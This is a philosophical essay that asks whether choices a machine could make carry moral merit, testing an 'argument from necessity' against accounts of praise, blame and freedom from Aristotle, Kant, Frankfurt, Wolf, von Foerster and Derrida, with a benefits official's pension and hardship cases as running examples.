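# Whether a Decision a Machine Could Make Can Carry Moral Merit

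## The argument from necessity, step by step

A person has moral merit when they deserve moral praise for an act or decision. Philosophers have usually thought that this takes some freedom, because nobody earns praise for what they could not help doing. Machines now make some decisions that people used to make, and two views have formed about what this means for merit. The argument from necessity is roughly that a choice fixed by necessity earns no praise or blame, so people may as well leave it to a machine. The opposing view is that decisions get their moral weight from deliberate human judgment under uncertainty, when nobody knows the odds of the outcomes, and that people lose something when they hand such decisions over. The dispute has practical consequences for public authorities that automate decisions and armies that automate weapons.

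An official in a benefits office has two files to deal with. In the pension case, a man has applied for a state pension. He has reached the right age, paid contributions for enough years, and submitted the right papers. Under the regulations, anybody who meets these conditions gets the pension, so she grants it. In the hardship case, a woman owes the office money because it overpaid her for most of a year. The official may waive the debt if repayment would cause hardship, but the regulations don't define hardship. The woman has some savings, a sick son and a job that may not last the winter. The official has to decide whether to waive the debt.

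The pension case calls for a rule-fixed decision, meaning that the facts and the accepted rules allow only one correct answer. In the hardship case, the official has discretion, the legal authority to choose among several lawful outcomes. To use it she needs judgment, the ability to decide what to do in a particular case when no rule settles it.

### Terms

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished two senses of "decision". The narrow sense covers only the selection of a course of action, such as picking any card for a card trick. The broad sense also includes the investigating and weighing beforehand. In the narrow sense, the official does much the same thing with both files when she ticks a box. The two cases differ in the broad sense, because nearly all the work in the hardship case comes before the tick.

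Praise and blame, in the sense that matters for merit, go to a person for doing something. They differ from pleasure or annoyance at a result, since a farmer may be delighted with the rain without giving it any credit. A person is morally responsible for something when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for moral responsibility that most accounts share. The person's action must be causally connected to the outcome, the person must be able to know and consider the possible consequences, and the person must be free to choose. The argument from necessity concerns the third condition.

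Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to others and to bear the consequences, whether or not one deserves blame. The head of the benefits office may have to account to parliament for a mistake she first read about in the newspaper. People ordinarily don't distinguish being accountable from deserving blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes the overlap, but the distinction is important here.

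### The four steps

The argument runs like this:

1. A choice that necessity fixes earns neither praise nor blame.
2. Necessity fixes any choice that a machine could make.
3. So a choice that a machine could make earns neither praise nor blame.
4. Whatever earns neither, people can hand to a machine without moral loss.

Steps 3 and 4 together give the conclusion that people lose nothing morally by handing over any choice a machine could make. A machine "could make" a choice if some machine that exists or could be built would reliably reach an acceptable verdict on it.

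This argument is reconstructed from several authors, whose writings do not support every step equally well. Step 1 goes back to Epicurus, who held in *Letter to Menoeceus* that some things happen of necessity, some by chance and some through our own agency, that necessity destroys responsibility, and that praise and blame attach to our own free actions. Descartes wrote in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) that people do not praise automata for moving exactly as their designer meant them to, because automata have to move that way. People praise the designer instead, who acted freely in building them. He then applied the same principle to belief, arguing that it is more to a person's credit to embrace a truth voluntarily than because he cannot help it.

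Step 1 depends on a particular idea of praise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* contrasts a broadly Kantian approach, on which praise responds to a person as the free chooser of her deed, with a utilitarian one, on which the social benefits of praising justify it. A utilitarian manager could sensibly praise the official for granting pensions promptly, whether or not the decisions were necessitated, as long as the praise helped prevent delays. Step 1 is therefore plausible for deserved praise, but much less so for praise as a management tool. Since merit concerns deserved praise, this limits step 1 but does not refute it.

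The pension case supports step 1 less well than it first seems to. Hardly anyone would praise the official for granting a pension to a man who met every condition, but she would deserve serious blame if she refused it because she disliked his accent. The rules determine what she ought to decide, but she can still decide otherwise. There is also a more ordinary explanation for why she gets no praise for granting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* observes that minor wrongs may reasonably earn blame, while minimally decent behaviour seems too little for praise. Granting the pension is the least she owes the man, and perhaps that, rather than necessity, is the whole reason she earns no praise.

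Step 4 has two well-known forerunners. *Leibniz On Computers* quotes a 1685 manuscript in which Leibniz, who designed a calculating machine, complained that it was unworthy of excellent men to lose hours "like slaves" in calculation. His complaint is about wasted talent, but an astronomer could waste his talent on work that still earned him some credit. The biologist Huxley (1870), in *On Descartes' "Discourse Touching the Method of Using One's Reason Rightly"*, went much further and said he would gladly become "a sort of clock" if he then always thought what was true and did what was right.

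An ordinary promise casts doubt on step 4. A man who visits a friend in hospital because he promised to shows minimal decency and earns no particular praise. Yet if he sent a machine with a screen to sit by the bed instead, most people would think that something morally important had been lost. A defender of step 4 can reply that "moral loss" means only loss of merit. That makes the step true but trivial, since no merit can be lost where there was none. The step then no longer shows that any decision may be handed over to a machine, because a decision can matter morally in ways other than the merit of the person who makes it.

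The argument depends most on step 2, which has the least support. Descartes claimed only that when a machine does something, it does it by necessity. Step 2 has to make the stronger claim that necessity fixes the choice no matter who makes it, including the official. A smoke alarm that wakes a household does so because its circuit makes it. A neighbour who sees the smoke and hammers on the door does what the alarm could have done, but the alarm's circuit does not make his act necessary, and the family will thank him for it.

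The cybernetician von Foerster (1991), in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, came closer to what step 2 needs when he said that the framework in which people ask a decidable question has already decided it, whoever works out the answer. This fits the pension case well, but it gives no reason to think that every question a machine can handle is of the same kind. Epicurus, Descartes, Leibniz, Huxley and von Foerster together supply the ideas for the argument, but none of them combines the four steps in these texts, and some would surely have objected to the result.

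### The rival view

The opposing view also goes into steps:

1. A decision carries moral merit when a person reaches it by deliberate judgment, with no rule that settles the matter and no certainty about how things will turn out.
2. A machine that carries out a procedure does not judge in this sense, even if its verdict is the one a good judge would have given.
3. So when people hand such a decision to a machine, the decision no longer has the merit it could have had.
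4. Where the decision weighs heavily on somebody's life, this is a moral loss and a reason to keep the decision with a person.

This argument is also a composite. Derrida wrote in *Force of Law* that a judge whose rule guarantees the answer is a calculating machine and not "just, free and responsible", though he also withheld that description from a judge who ignores all rules. According to Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum held that people can program deciding but that choosing comes from judgment. Mill thought in *On Liberty* (1859) that it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for automatons, even ones that could build houses and try cases.

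Both sides can accept that a choice earns no credit if the person had no freedom in making it. They can also agree almost completely on the pension case, though a follower of Derrida would presumably judge an official who only applied rules more harshly than a defender of the argument from necessity would.

The argument from necessity and the rival view disagree about the hardship case. Suppose somebody builds a program from thousands of old hardship files, and experienced officials find its decisions as acceptable as their own. By step 2 of the argument from necessity, the official's decision was fixed all along, and she earned no moral merit by reading the file twice and worrying about the son. On the rival view, the program doesn't change the fact that she settled a question no rule had settled for her.

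The rival view is strong on that point but weaker when applied to the debtor. She wants a fair answer, preferably before winter. If the program gives her the same waiver three months sooner, defenders of the rival view must say what she has lost or admit that the loss falls on the official or on society. Mill would have accepted that, since he worried about what happens to people who no longer choose. It remains unclear whether that loss justifies making her wait.

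### Whatever is necessary can be mechanised

Step 2 probably owes much of its appeal to a related claim that is far easier to believe, that whatever is necessary can be mechanised. If the facts and the rules leave one correct answer, somebody can write a program that applies the rules. Even this claim has exceptions. As Moor points out, logic determines whether a given computer program will ever stop running, yet no single program can work out the answer for all programs. The claim is close enough to true for pension regulations.

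But it points the wrong way. Write N for choices that necessity fixes, M for choices a machine could make, and E for choices that earn praise or blame. The argument from necessity needs this form:

- No N is E.
- Every M is N.
- So no M is E.

This is valid. If the premises are true, the conclusion has to be true as well. Put the easier claim in place of step 2 and the form becomes:

- No N is E.
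- Every N is M.
- So no M is E.

This argument is invalid. No nun is married, and every nun is a woman, but it does not follow that no woman is married. Logicians call this mistake an illicit minor: the conclusion covers all women, while the premises give information only about nuns. If some choices are fixed by necessity, it does follow that some choices a machine could make earn neither praise nor blame. Few people on the rival side would dispute that, and they would readily hand the pension file to a machine.

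To reach step 3, a defender needs the converse, that any decision a machine could make is necessary, which is hard to believe. Moor gives the example of computers that played good checkers when no known method guaranteed a win or a draw. The rules of checkers leave a player free to choose among several moves, and the machine still picked good ones. The machine's program did fix its move, as a defender might reply, but that necessity is in the machine's workings, and we can't infer anything from it about a human player who makes the same move after ten minutes' thought.

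Machines that draw lots are a smaller problem. The result of a fair lottery draw isn't necessary, at least in the sense that the rules don't determine the winner, so a defender would have to widen step 2 to "necessity or chance". Epicurus left room for this, since he reserved praise and blame for our own actions and excluded both chance and necessity. This change would not resolve the case of the neighbour at the door.

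Steps 1 and 2 also have a strange consequence. Together they imply that if a decision earns praise, no machine could make it. Programmers could therefore show that a doctor never deserved credit for spotting a rare infection by building a machine that could spot it too, even years later, since "could" covers machines that nobody had built at the time. It is hard to see why her merit should depend on their success, which would not change what she knew, what she noticed or why she took the trouble.

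### Four separate questions

The argument slides from credit to delegation in a single step, and discussions of it easily slide further. There are at least four questions to ask about any decision that a machine might take over:

- Does the person who makes it deserve credit?
- May people delegate it?
- Who answers for it afterwards?
- Could a machine deserve credit for making it?

An answer to one of these questions seldom settles another. A careful driver deserves some credit for her care, but Moor argued that if computers drove with far fewer deaths, there would be a persuasive moral case for letting them drive. A decision can therefore earn credit and still be suitable for delegation. A lack of credit isn't enough to permit delegation, since hardly anyone earns praise for voting, yet in most elections a voter may not send a machine to choose for him. Delegation also requires more than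 ability. In Moor's example, many people may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them. Similarly, a program that handled hardship files brilliantly would have no authority over anybody's debt until someone entitled to grant that authority did so.

Who must answer for a decision is a separate question again, because accountability can be heavy even when the decision had almost no merit. Suppose the office automates pensions and a fault in the program turns away a thousand eligible people. No official weighed their claims, and perhaps nobody deserves much blame, but someone still needs to explain what happened and pay the arrears.

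The argument from necessity requires that no machine could ever deserve praise for a choice, because otherwise step 3 would be false. Descartes thought that his automata could not deserve credit, and he gave it to their designer. That is an awkward precedent for anyone who thinks merit disappears once a machine takes over, because somebody also wrote the pension program and was free to do it well or badly. Even if a machine can't deserve credit, that settles only what the machine deserves. The neighbour deserves no less credit because the smoke alarm deserves none for waking the family.

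## Kinds of necessity and whether they cancel praise and blame

People say "I had to" about very different situations, and step 1 of the argument from necessity covers them all with one word. Suppose the benefits official waives the debt in the hardship case and says afterwards that she had to. She might mean any of these things:

- The state of the world before her birth, together with the laws of nature, made it inevitable that she would grant the waiver. This is causal determination.
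- The debtor's brother had threatened to burn her house down if she refused. This is practical compulsion, where the alternatives are open but cost more than a sensible person would pay.
- The office had promised the woman in writing that she could keep the money, so it would have been wrong to claim it back. This is moral requirement.
- Nobody threatened her and no promise bound her, but once she had read about the son she could not bring herself to sign a refusal. This is volitional necessity, the inability to will anything else.

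Step 1 holds for a kind of necessity only if praise and blame both lapse under it, and they don't always lapse together.

### Force and threats

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Crisp's translation), Aristotle observed that people praise and blame voluntary acts but pardon involuntary ones and occasionally even pity them. His standard for compulsion was strict. The cause must be external and the person must contribute nothing, as when a whirlwind carries him off (Standard Ebooks edition). Nobody can sensibly blame him for breaking a greenhouse when he lands, or praise him if his landing happens to stop a burglar, because he hasn't done anything.

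A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm is in a different position. Aristotle said in *Book 3* that nobody throws goods away voluntarily in the abstract, but any sensible person would do it to save himself and his crew. He called such acts mixed and thought them more like voluntary acts, because they are worth choosing at the time. The captain contributes a great deal to the act, since he decides that the cargo must go and gives the order.

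When the owner of the crates complains, the captain will say that he had no choice, meaning that the alternative was so bad that no sensible person would have taken it. He did have a choice, since he could have kept the cargo and drowned. If he is right about the storm, he did the right thing, and that is why the owner should stop blaming him. A justified act can still earn praise. A captain who sees the danger early and sacrifices his own valuable cargo deserves some credit, and one who dithers until a sailor dies deserves blame.

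Aristotle also thought that people sometimes earn praise for enduring something shameful for a great end. When they give in to pressure that no one could withstand, he thought they earn pardon but not praise. He allowed that there may be acts a person should die rather than commit, so "I had no choice" is a poor defence for a captain who throws passengers overboard to lighten the ship.

It can be hard to say whether a threatened person could have refused. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), a mugger tells a man called Keyne to choose between his money and his life, and Keyne hands over his wallet. He could have refused in the sense that he controlled his arm and knew how to say no, but not if we hold fixed that he was rational and valued his life far above the money. The pressure of a threat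 also comes in degrees, and there seems to be no precise point at which it removes the ability to refuse.

Practical compulsion often removes blame, but whether the person still earns praise depends heavily on why they gave way. A man who donates to a hospital at gunpoint earns no praise for generosity, since he gave the money to save himself. The captain also acts under pressure, but he may still deserve praise because saving the crew is a good reason and it is his own.

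### Moral requirement

A moral requirement makes an act necessary only in the sense that the alternatives are wrong. The alternatives are still available, as in the pension case, and people blame those who take them.

Many philosophers think that moral requirements presuppose freedom. According to a principle usually associated with Kant, "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this principle in an argument about Kristin, who robs a bank. If Kristin is blameworthy, she ought not to have robbed it, and if she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained. So if she is blameworthy, she could have refrained. The argument works much less well for praise, because someone who does a praiseworthy thing has acted as she should, and it doesn't follow from "ought implies can" that she could have acted any other way.

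Moral requirement cancels neither praise nor blame, though small duties earn very little praise. A witness who testifies against a violent gang may be doing no more than her duty, but people will still admire her more than a colleague who brings a cake to work without being obliged to. Kant went further and held that acting from duty gives an act its moral worth, but this conclusion does not depend on his view.

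### Hume and Kant on causal determination

If causal determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature make every event inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists human deliberation and choice among those events. Philosophers have long disputed whether this inevitability would cancel praise and blame, and Hume and Kant gave nearly opposite answers.

Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that praise and blame need necessity, which is nearly the opposite of step 1. By necessity he meant the regular connection between people's characters, motives and acts, which lets us predict that an honest friend won't steal. Acts are brief, and Hume thought they reflect well or badly on a person only when they come from something lasting in the person's character. Without that connection, he argued, a man would be as innocent after a terrible crime as on the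 day he was born.

Hume was surely right that an act has to come from the person in some way. If the official's hand twitches and ticks the waiver box, she earns no credit for kindness. But this doesn't require determinism. A man's honesty can explain why he returned a lost wallet even if there was a small chance that he would keep it, so a strong tendency would be enough.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argued against the idea that a person is free as long as the causes of the act lie inside them. He considered a thief whose theft followed by natural law from earlier events. The thief can't change the past, so Kant asked how he could have left the theft undone. Kant dismissed as a wretched subterfuge the answer that the causes were the thief's own desires. He said that such freedom would be no better than that of a turnspit, a clockwork device for roasting meat that also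 moves by itself once somebody has wound it up. He instead placed freedom outside the chain of natural causes, in a self that isn't in time. Few philosophers now accept this solution.

Followers of Hume can point out that the turnspit keeps turning when the meat is burnt, whereas the official changes her mind when she learns that the son is ill. Perhaps that responsiveness to reasons is the freedom that matters. Many compatibilists, who think people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true, now say something like this. A Kantian will answer that earlier causes produced the official's responsiveness too.

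Derk Pereboom gave Kant's side a modern argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* summarises. He describes four cases in which a man commits a murder. In the first, other people manipulate him directly. In the second, they program him long in advance. In the third, they indoctrinate him strongly as a child. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that no relevant difference separates any case from the next, so if the manipulated man isn't responsible, the ordinary man isn't either. A compatibilist has to find a relevant difference or accept that the manipulated man is responsible. The third case looks like the best place to find one, since indoctrination might damage a child's ability to weigh reasons, but a defender of Pereboom can stipulate that it didn't.

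Ordinary practice seems to favour Hume, though it is weaker evidence than it looks. In another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example, Denise picks up Kevin's mail while he is on holiday, and it would be absurd for him to postpone his gratitude until physicists have decided whether determinism is true. But Kevin may be assuming without much thought that determinism is false, and he might feel differently if he became convinced that it was true.

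### Frankfurt's counterexample

Kant's question about the thief relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The principle is intuitive. If Kurt steals John's lunch, people blame him, but they mostly stop if they learn that a bully forced him or that somebody had brainwashed him. If determinism is true, however, the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, so nobody could ever have done otherwise and, by this principle, nobody is responsible for anything.

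Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that the principle is false. He noticed that the circumstances that make an act unavoidable usually also bring it about, as when a hypnotist makes somebody steal. But something might make an act unavoidable without playing any part in producing it.

Frankfurt's early examples involve threats. Jones has decided, for his own reasons, to do something. Then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones is so stubborn that he carries out his decisions at any cost, the threat makes no difference, and he is as responsible as he would have been without it. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is hardly responsible. Jones might also be a reasonable man who would have given in to the threat but acts purely for his original reasons. Frankfurt thought that this Jones would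 be fully responsible, even though the threat would have led him to do the same thing anyway.

A critic can reply that a reasonable Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with something nobody could defy. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would prefer not to reveal his involvement, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make Jones decide as Black wishes, perhaps with a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. Black can tell in advance because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other.

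Jones decides on the act for his own reasons and carries it out, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have intervened at any move towards a different decision. Yet without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt concluded that it would be unreasonable to excuse Jones because of Black, or to withhold praise from him if the act was good. He added that a suitably programmed machine could take Black's place.

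Frankfurt also argued that "I couldn't help it" usually works as an excuse because people assume the speaker is telling them why he acted. If he acted for other reasons and knows it, the excuse is disingenuous. Frankfurt proposed replacing the old principle with one on which a person is not responsible for an act if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. The word "only" matters because a man might be unable to do otherwise and still be doing what he really wants.

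Black guarantees the decision itself, which makes his case much more radical than one with an ordinary backup. Locke described a man who wakes in a room with someone he has longed to see and gladly stays, not knowing that the door is locked. He can't leave, but he can still decide to leave and try the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Locke's case doesn't refute the principle, because whatever the man is responsible for was avoidable. The same is true of the neighbour who hammers on the door when the smoke alarm was about to go off anyway. The family would have woken either way, but the neighbour could have stayed in bed.

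### The dilemma objection

Robert Kane and David Widerker raised the most influential objection to Frankfurt's case. It concerns the twitch, or whatever other sign Black uses to tell what Jones is about to decide. Either that sign guarantees Jones's decision or it doesn't.

If the sign guarantees Jones's decision, a prior cause has already settled what he will decide. Anyone who thinks determinism cancels responsibility will then deny that he is responsible, and Frankfurt can't assume without argument that they are wrong. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones might still have decided differently after Black saw it, so he had an alternative after all. Either way, the example doesn't show someone who is clearly responsible and clearly had no alternative.

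Pereboom, although he thinks determinism does cancel responsibility, answered with a case designed to avoid the dilemma. Joe is inclined to claim an illegal tax deduction, and only a strong moral reason could change his mind. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him, and if one does, he may still go ahead. A neuroscientist has secretly implanted a device that will make Joe decide to cheat if a moral reason ever occurs to him with enough force. None does, and Joe cheats without the device activating. He seems responsible, and nothing determined his choice. But he couldn't have chosen honesty, because he would first have needed a strong moral reason, which would have activated the device.

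This reply is clever but does not end the dispute. A critic can say that Joe had an alternative that mattered, since he could have thought harder about whether cheating was wrong. The device would then have interrupted him, and most people would blame him less. Alfred Mele and David Robb instead removed the prior sign. In their example, Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes the same decision on his own at that moment. The worry is that blocking every other path through someone's brain may amount to determining the choice.

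Some philosophers think the strategy goes wrong earlier. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* takes a compatibilist position, which Frankfurt's conclusion would presumably support, but it claims that people accept that conclusion because of a bad argument. Another response is that Jones never lost the ability that matters. A healthy driver stranded in the wilderness can drive in one sense, although there is no car for miles. Similarly, Jones keeps his general ability to choose differently as long as Black doesn't intervene. If responsibility requires only this general ability, the principle survives Frankfurt's case, but it no longer threatens the responsibility of people in a deterministic world, who keep plenty of abilities that they aren't using.

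Even if Frankfurt's case succeeds, it doesn't settle whether causal determination cancels responsibility. Black never intervenes, so his role is easy to ignore, but if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature do produce Jones's decision. Frankfurt's argument supports a narrower conclusion that still damages step 1: the fact that a choice was unavoidable doesn't by itself show that it earns neither praise nor blame. We also have to ask what made it unavoidable and whether that is why the person chose it.

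### Wolf's asymmetry

The philosopher Susan Wolf argued in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) that a person can deserve praise for a good act she could not have avoided, but not blame for a bad one. In passages quoted in the blog essay *Wolf's "Asymmetrical Freedom"* (2021), she complained that philosophers had worked mostly with examples of wrongdoing and had seldom looked at good acts. People who say of someone that "he couldn't hurt a fly" are praising him. A friend who says she couldn't resist bringing a present is showing how strong the friendship is, and nobody would call her weak-willed.

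Wolf argues that to deserve praise, a person who does the right thing must be someone who would have acted differently if there had been good reason to. Since there was no such reason, it doesn't matter that she couldn't have acted differently as things stood. A person who does wrong acts against good reasons that do exist, and it is fair to blame him only if he could have followed them in his actual situation. Wolf described somebody raised entirely among bad examples, who has never had access to the reasons for behaving better. On her view, he isn't to blame if he could not have been otherwise.

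The argument about Kristin and the bank supports the blame half of Wolf's asymmetry, because "ought implies can" requires that blameworthy people had alternatives but implies nothing about praiseworthy people. Several later philosophers have kept the asymmetry. Dana Nelkin built a book-length theory around it. According to *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility* (2014), a review of her book of the same name, she holds that a person is responsible for an act if and only if the person acts with the ability to recognise and act for good reasons.

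Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, objected that Frankfurt's method works for bad acts too. In one of their two cases, Martha sees a child struggling in the sea and rescues him without considering anything else. If she had considered leaving him, irresistible guilt would have made her rescue him. In the other, Joe has decided to push a child off a pier. Max has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that will make him do it if he wavers. Joe pushes the child without wavering, so the device stays idle, and the child drowns. Martha deserves praise and Joe deserves blame, although neither could have done otherwise.

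Fischer and Ravizza think Wolf generalised from too few examples. In her cases of blameless wrongdoing, such as kleptomania or a terrible childhood, whatever removes the alternatives also produces the act. Max's device removes the alternatives without producing the act. They allow that a weaker asymmetry might survive if we set aside cases like Joe's. Some people would then deserve praise for good acts even though whatever made those acts inevitable also produced them, while nobody would deserve blame for bad acts of the same sort. They call this a "highly attenuated" version and doubt that it would relieve the old worries about determinism.

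The critics are probably right about Joe, since it is very hard to believe that Max's device excuses him. One way to defend Wolf is to deny that the main question is whether the person could have done otherwise. *Alternatives and responsibility*, which accepts the asymmetry, holds that when we assign responsibility we should ask mainly whether the person *should* have done otherwise. It is natural to say that Joe should have. Whether that helps Wolf depends on whether "should" implies "could" in Joe's case, and the critics will say that he is a counterexample to that too.

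The weaker asymmetry is enough to cast doubt on step 1. Joe's case doesn't show how causal determination affects praise, because causal determination does not wait in the background. If Wolf is right about causal determination, many people in a deterministic world could deserve praise for choices that necessity fixed. Step 1 would then be false of causal determination, even though causal determination would still cancel blame.

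### What people cannot bring themselves to do

According to tradition, Luther said "Here I stand. I can do no other" when he refused to recant before Charles V. If he meant it, his conscience had left him no alternative, and many people admire him more because of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more ordinary example of a person who refuses to torture someone for money. Most people would find accepting unthinkable, and that hardly seems to make them less decent.

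Frankfurt discussed such cases in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) and introduced the term "volitional necessity" for them. An addict who gives in to a craving may lack the strength to resist it, but Luther wasn't trying to recant and failing. On Frankfurt's account, a person under volitional necessity is unwilling to act against what he cares about and unwilling to change that unwillingness. He may not have chosen to care so much, but the constraint comes from his own will, so it is odd to treat it as an excuse.

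In *Moral Incapacity* (1993), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that when someone says "I can't" about an act they find morally impossible, they are often announcing a conclusion they reached by thinking about what to do, not discovering a limit as they would if they couldn't lift a piano. The official who says she can't sign the refusal would presumably succeed if she tried. She is incapable in the sense that, given what she cares about, she will not try. Williams took incapacities of this kind to express a person's character, so the official's would show something about her that we might reasonably praise.

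The Roman statesman Cato was said to be good because he could not be otherwise. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic of Hume, replied that this, taken strictly, praises Cato's constitution, which was no more his own work than his existence was. We can admire a fine character as we admire a fine voice, but Reid thought it a mistake to give the owner moral credit for it.

The usual answer is that people help to make their own characters. Luther may have been unable to recant in 1521, but he became that way through earlier choices in which he had alternatives. Philosophers call this explanation tracing. It also explains why we blame a man who punches someone when too drunk to control himself, since he could have stopped drinking earlier. Philosophers who think moral responsibility requires alternatives can therefore still praise Luther.

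Tracing a refusal back to an earlier struggle fits some people better than others. A woman who had kind parents and has never been seriously tempted to be cruel might be offered money to humiliate a colleague and find that she can't even consider it. She may never have had such a struggle. By Reid's standard she deserves no credit for refusing, while someone who nearly accepted might deserve a good deal, which seems harsh to a kind person. The more natural verdict is Wolf's, that the woman deserves praise because she understood the reasons and acted on them.

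Blame usually survives volitional necessity too. A bigot who says he can't bring himself to shake a black colleague's hand is describing what is wrong with him, and few people would accept it as an excuse. Wolf would excuse him if his upbringing had made it impossible for him ever to see why he should shake it, but not merely because his aversion was strong.

### Where step 1 holds

Step 1 holds most clearly where something causes an act without going through the person's own reasons. The whirlwind does this, and so would Black's device if he switched it on. Blind panic comes close. Neither praise nor blame applies in these cases, but it is doubtful that the person made a choice at all. Ordinary threats and emergencies support step 1 only in part, since the captain may escape blame and still earn credit. Step 1 fails for moral requirement, and it fails for volitional necessity unless Reid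 is right about Cato.

Causal determination is the hardest kind to settle. Step 1 holds for it if Kant and Pereboom are right that nobody deserves praise or blame for what natural causes have made inevitable. But determinism covers every choice anyone makes, including choices no machine could make. If it cancels merit, the official's decisions in the pension case and the hardship case had none, whether or not a machine could decide them.

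The argument also works only if "necessity" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2. In the kinds of necessity that most clearly cancel praise and blame, someone or something overpowers a person, and a program that can sort hardship files doesn't overpower the official.

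## Decisions that follow from a rule, and what a machine could do

According to step 2 of the argument from necessity, necessity fixes any choice a machine could make. Nothing overpowers the official when she reads a hardship file, so a defender of step 2 needs another kind of necessity, and rules seem to be a source of it. If the rules and the facts leave only one correct answer, that answer is in a sense necessary, whoever works it out. Von Foerster and Derrida both came close to saying that a person who merely follows a rule to its answer hasn't decided anything. Step 2 also requires that machines can handle only questions with answers of this kind.

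### Von Foerster on decidable questions

In his lecture on ethics and cybernetics, von Foerster asked whether the number 3,396,714 is divisible by two. It is, because its last digit is even, and he pointed out that the answer would come just as quickly if the number had seven million digits. Divisibility by three takes more work. The digits add up to 33, which is divisible by three, so the whole number is too. (This works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by three, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits.) Somebody adding up seven million digits by hand would need months and would probably make a mistake, but the rules of arithmetic already determine the answer.

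Von Foerster called such questions decidable. The people who ask them have already chosen a framework, in this case arithmetic, and rules that connect the question to an answer. Following the rules may take seconds or centuries, but it ends in a definite yes or no. He knew that this isn't true of all mathematics, since Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that even a carefully built logical system can contain questions it can't settle. But he thought undecidable questions were easy to find without Gödel's proof. His main example was the origin of the universe, which nobody witnessed and which different peoples have explained in different ways.

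From this he drew what he called his metaphysical postulate: "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." The apparent paradox comes from two ordinary meanings of "decide". A treasurer can decide whether £3,396,714 will divide equally among three charities, in the sense of finding out. Von Foerster kept the word for choosing. When nothing, not even logic, compels our answer, we are free to choose and responsible for what we chose. He thought many people found this responsibility hard to bear and had invented ways to avoid it, such as saying they had no choice or building hierarchies in which everyone was told what to do.

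Some questions he called undecidable look as though evidence could settle them. Two interviewers later suggested to him that astrophysicists had made the origin of the universe decidable. He answered that astrophysics is a game like chess, with its own rules about telescopes and spectra, and that the decision to play that game is the undecidable one. Sweeting quotes this exchange in *Undeciding the Decidable* and concludes from it that a question can be decidable even if nobody knows the answer, and undecidable however much evidence people collect.

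This reply preserves the distinction but weakens von Foerster's use of it. If choosing astrophysics is an undecidable decision, so is choosing to apply the pension regulations. The official took the job, and she could in principle refuse to apply a rule she thought monstrous. So she would be responsible for something even in the pension case, although the regulations leave only one correct answer.

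### Derrida on the judge as calculating machine

Derrida reached a similar view of rule-following by thinking about courts. His lecture *Force of Law*, printed in *Deconstruction and the Possibility of Justice* (Cornell, Rosenfeld and Carlson, 1992), separates law from justice. Law is a system of rules that people can state and calculate with. Justice, as he uses the word, is what we owe to a particular person, and no rule can fully capture it. He describes several aporias, or problems with no way through, that arise because a judge must use law to do justice.

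Derrida's first argument starts from a premise that Epicurus would have accepted, that we call a decision just or unjust only if the person who made it was free. But a just decision also has to follow a rule, since otherwise it would be a whim. So a judge must follow the law, and he must also endorse the rule for each case as if he were inventing it, even when he reaches exactly the result the law prescribes. Derrida called this "fresh judgment," a phrase he borrowed from the literary theorist Stanley Fish. Derrida therefore withheld the word "just" from a judge who only calculates, though that judge's decision may still be legal, and from one who ignores all rules or can't make up his mind.

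Derrida's second aporia concerns the undecidable. The judge has to take account of the rules and still decide the case of somebody whose situation no calculation can settle, which for Derrida is more than hesitating between two rules. A decision made without this ordeal would only be the running of a program. He added that even calculation depends on a decision that nobody calculated, the decision to calculate. Before the official can apply the pension regulations to the man's file, somebody has to decide to treat his old age as a matter for regulations.

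Derrida then asked when anyone could call a decision just. Before the judge decides, there is nothing to call just. Afterwards, the decision has followed some rule, whether an old one or a new one the judge made. If something guarantees that the rule is right, the judge was calculating; otherwise, nobody can be sure that the decision was just. Derrida accepted that there is therefore never a moment when we can call a decision or a person just. He even doubted that anyone could assure us that the judge had made a decision at all, rather than followed some hidden cause or calculation.

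Derrida was writing about justice, not merit, but in this passage he treats "just" as meaning free and responsible, and merit requires both. His argument is therefore awkward for anyone who uses it to defend the rival view, that the official earns something in the hardship case that a program could not. On Derrida's terms, neither she nor anyone else can ever say that she has earned it. She might still differ from the program, but nobody could identify a case that showed the difference.

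One reply is that praise doesn't need certainty. A man who visits his lonely neighbour every week may secretly be hoping for an inheritance. If he keeps visiting after learning that she has left everything to charity, we praise him on good evidence and accept that we could still be wrong. Derrida's argument would then show only that our praise can be mistaken.

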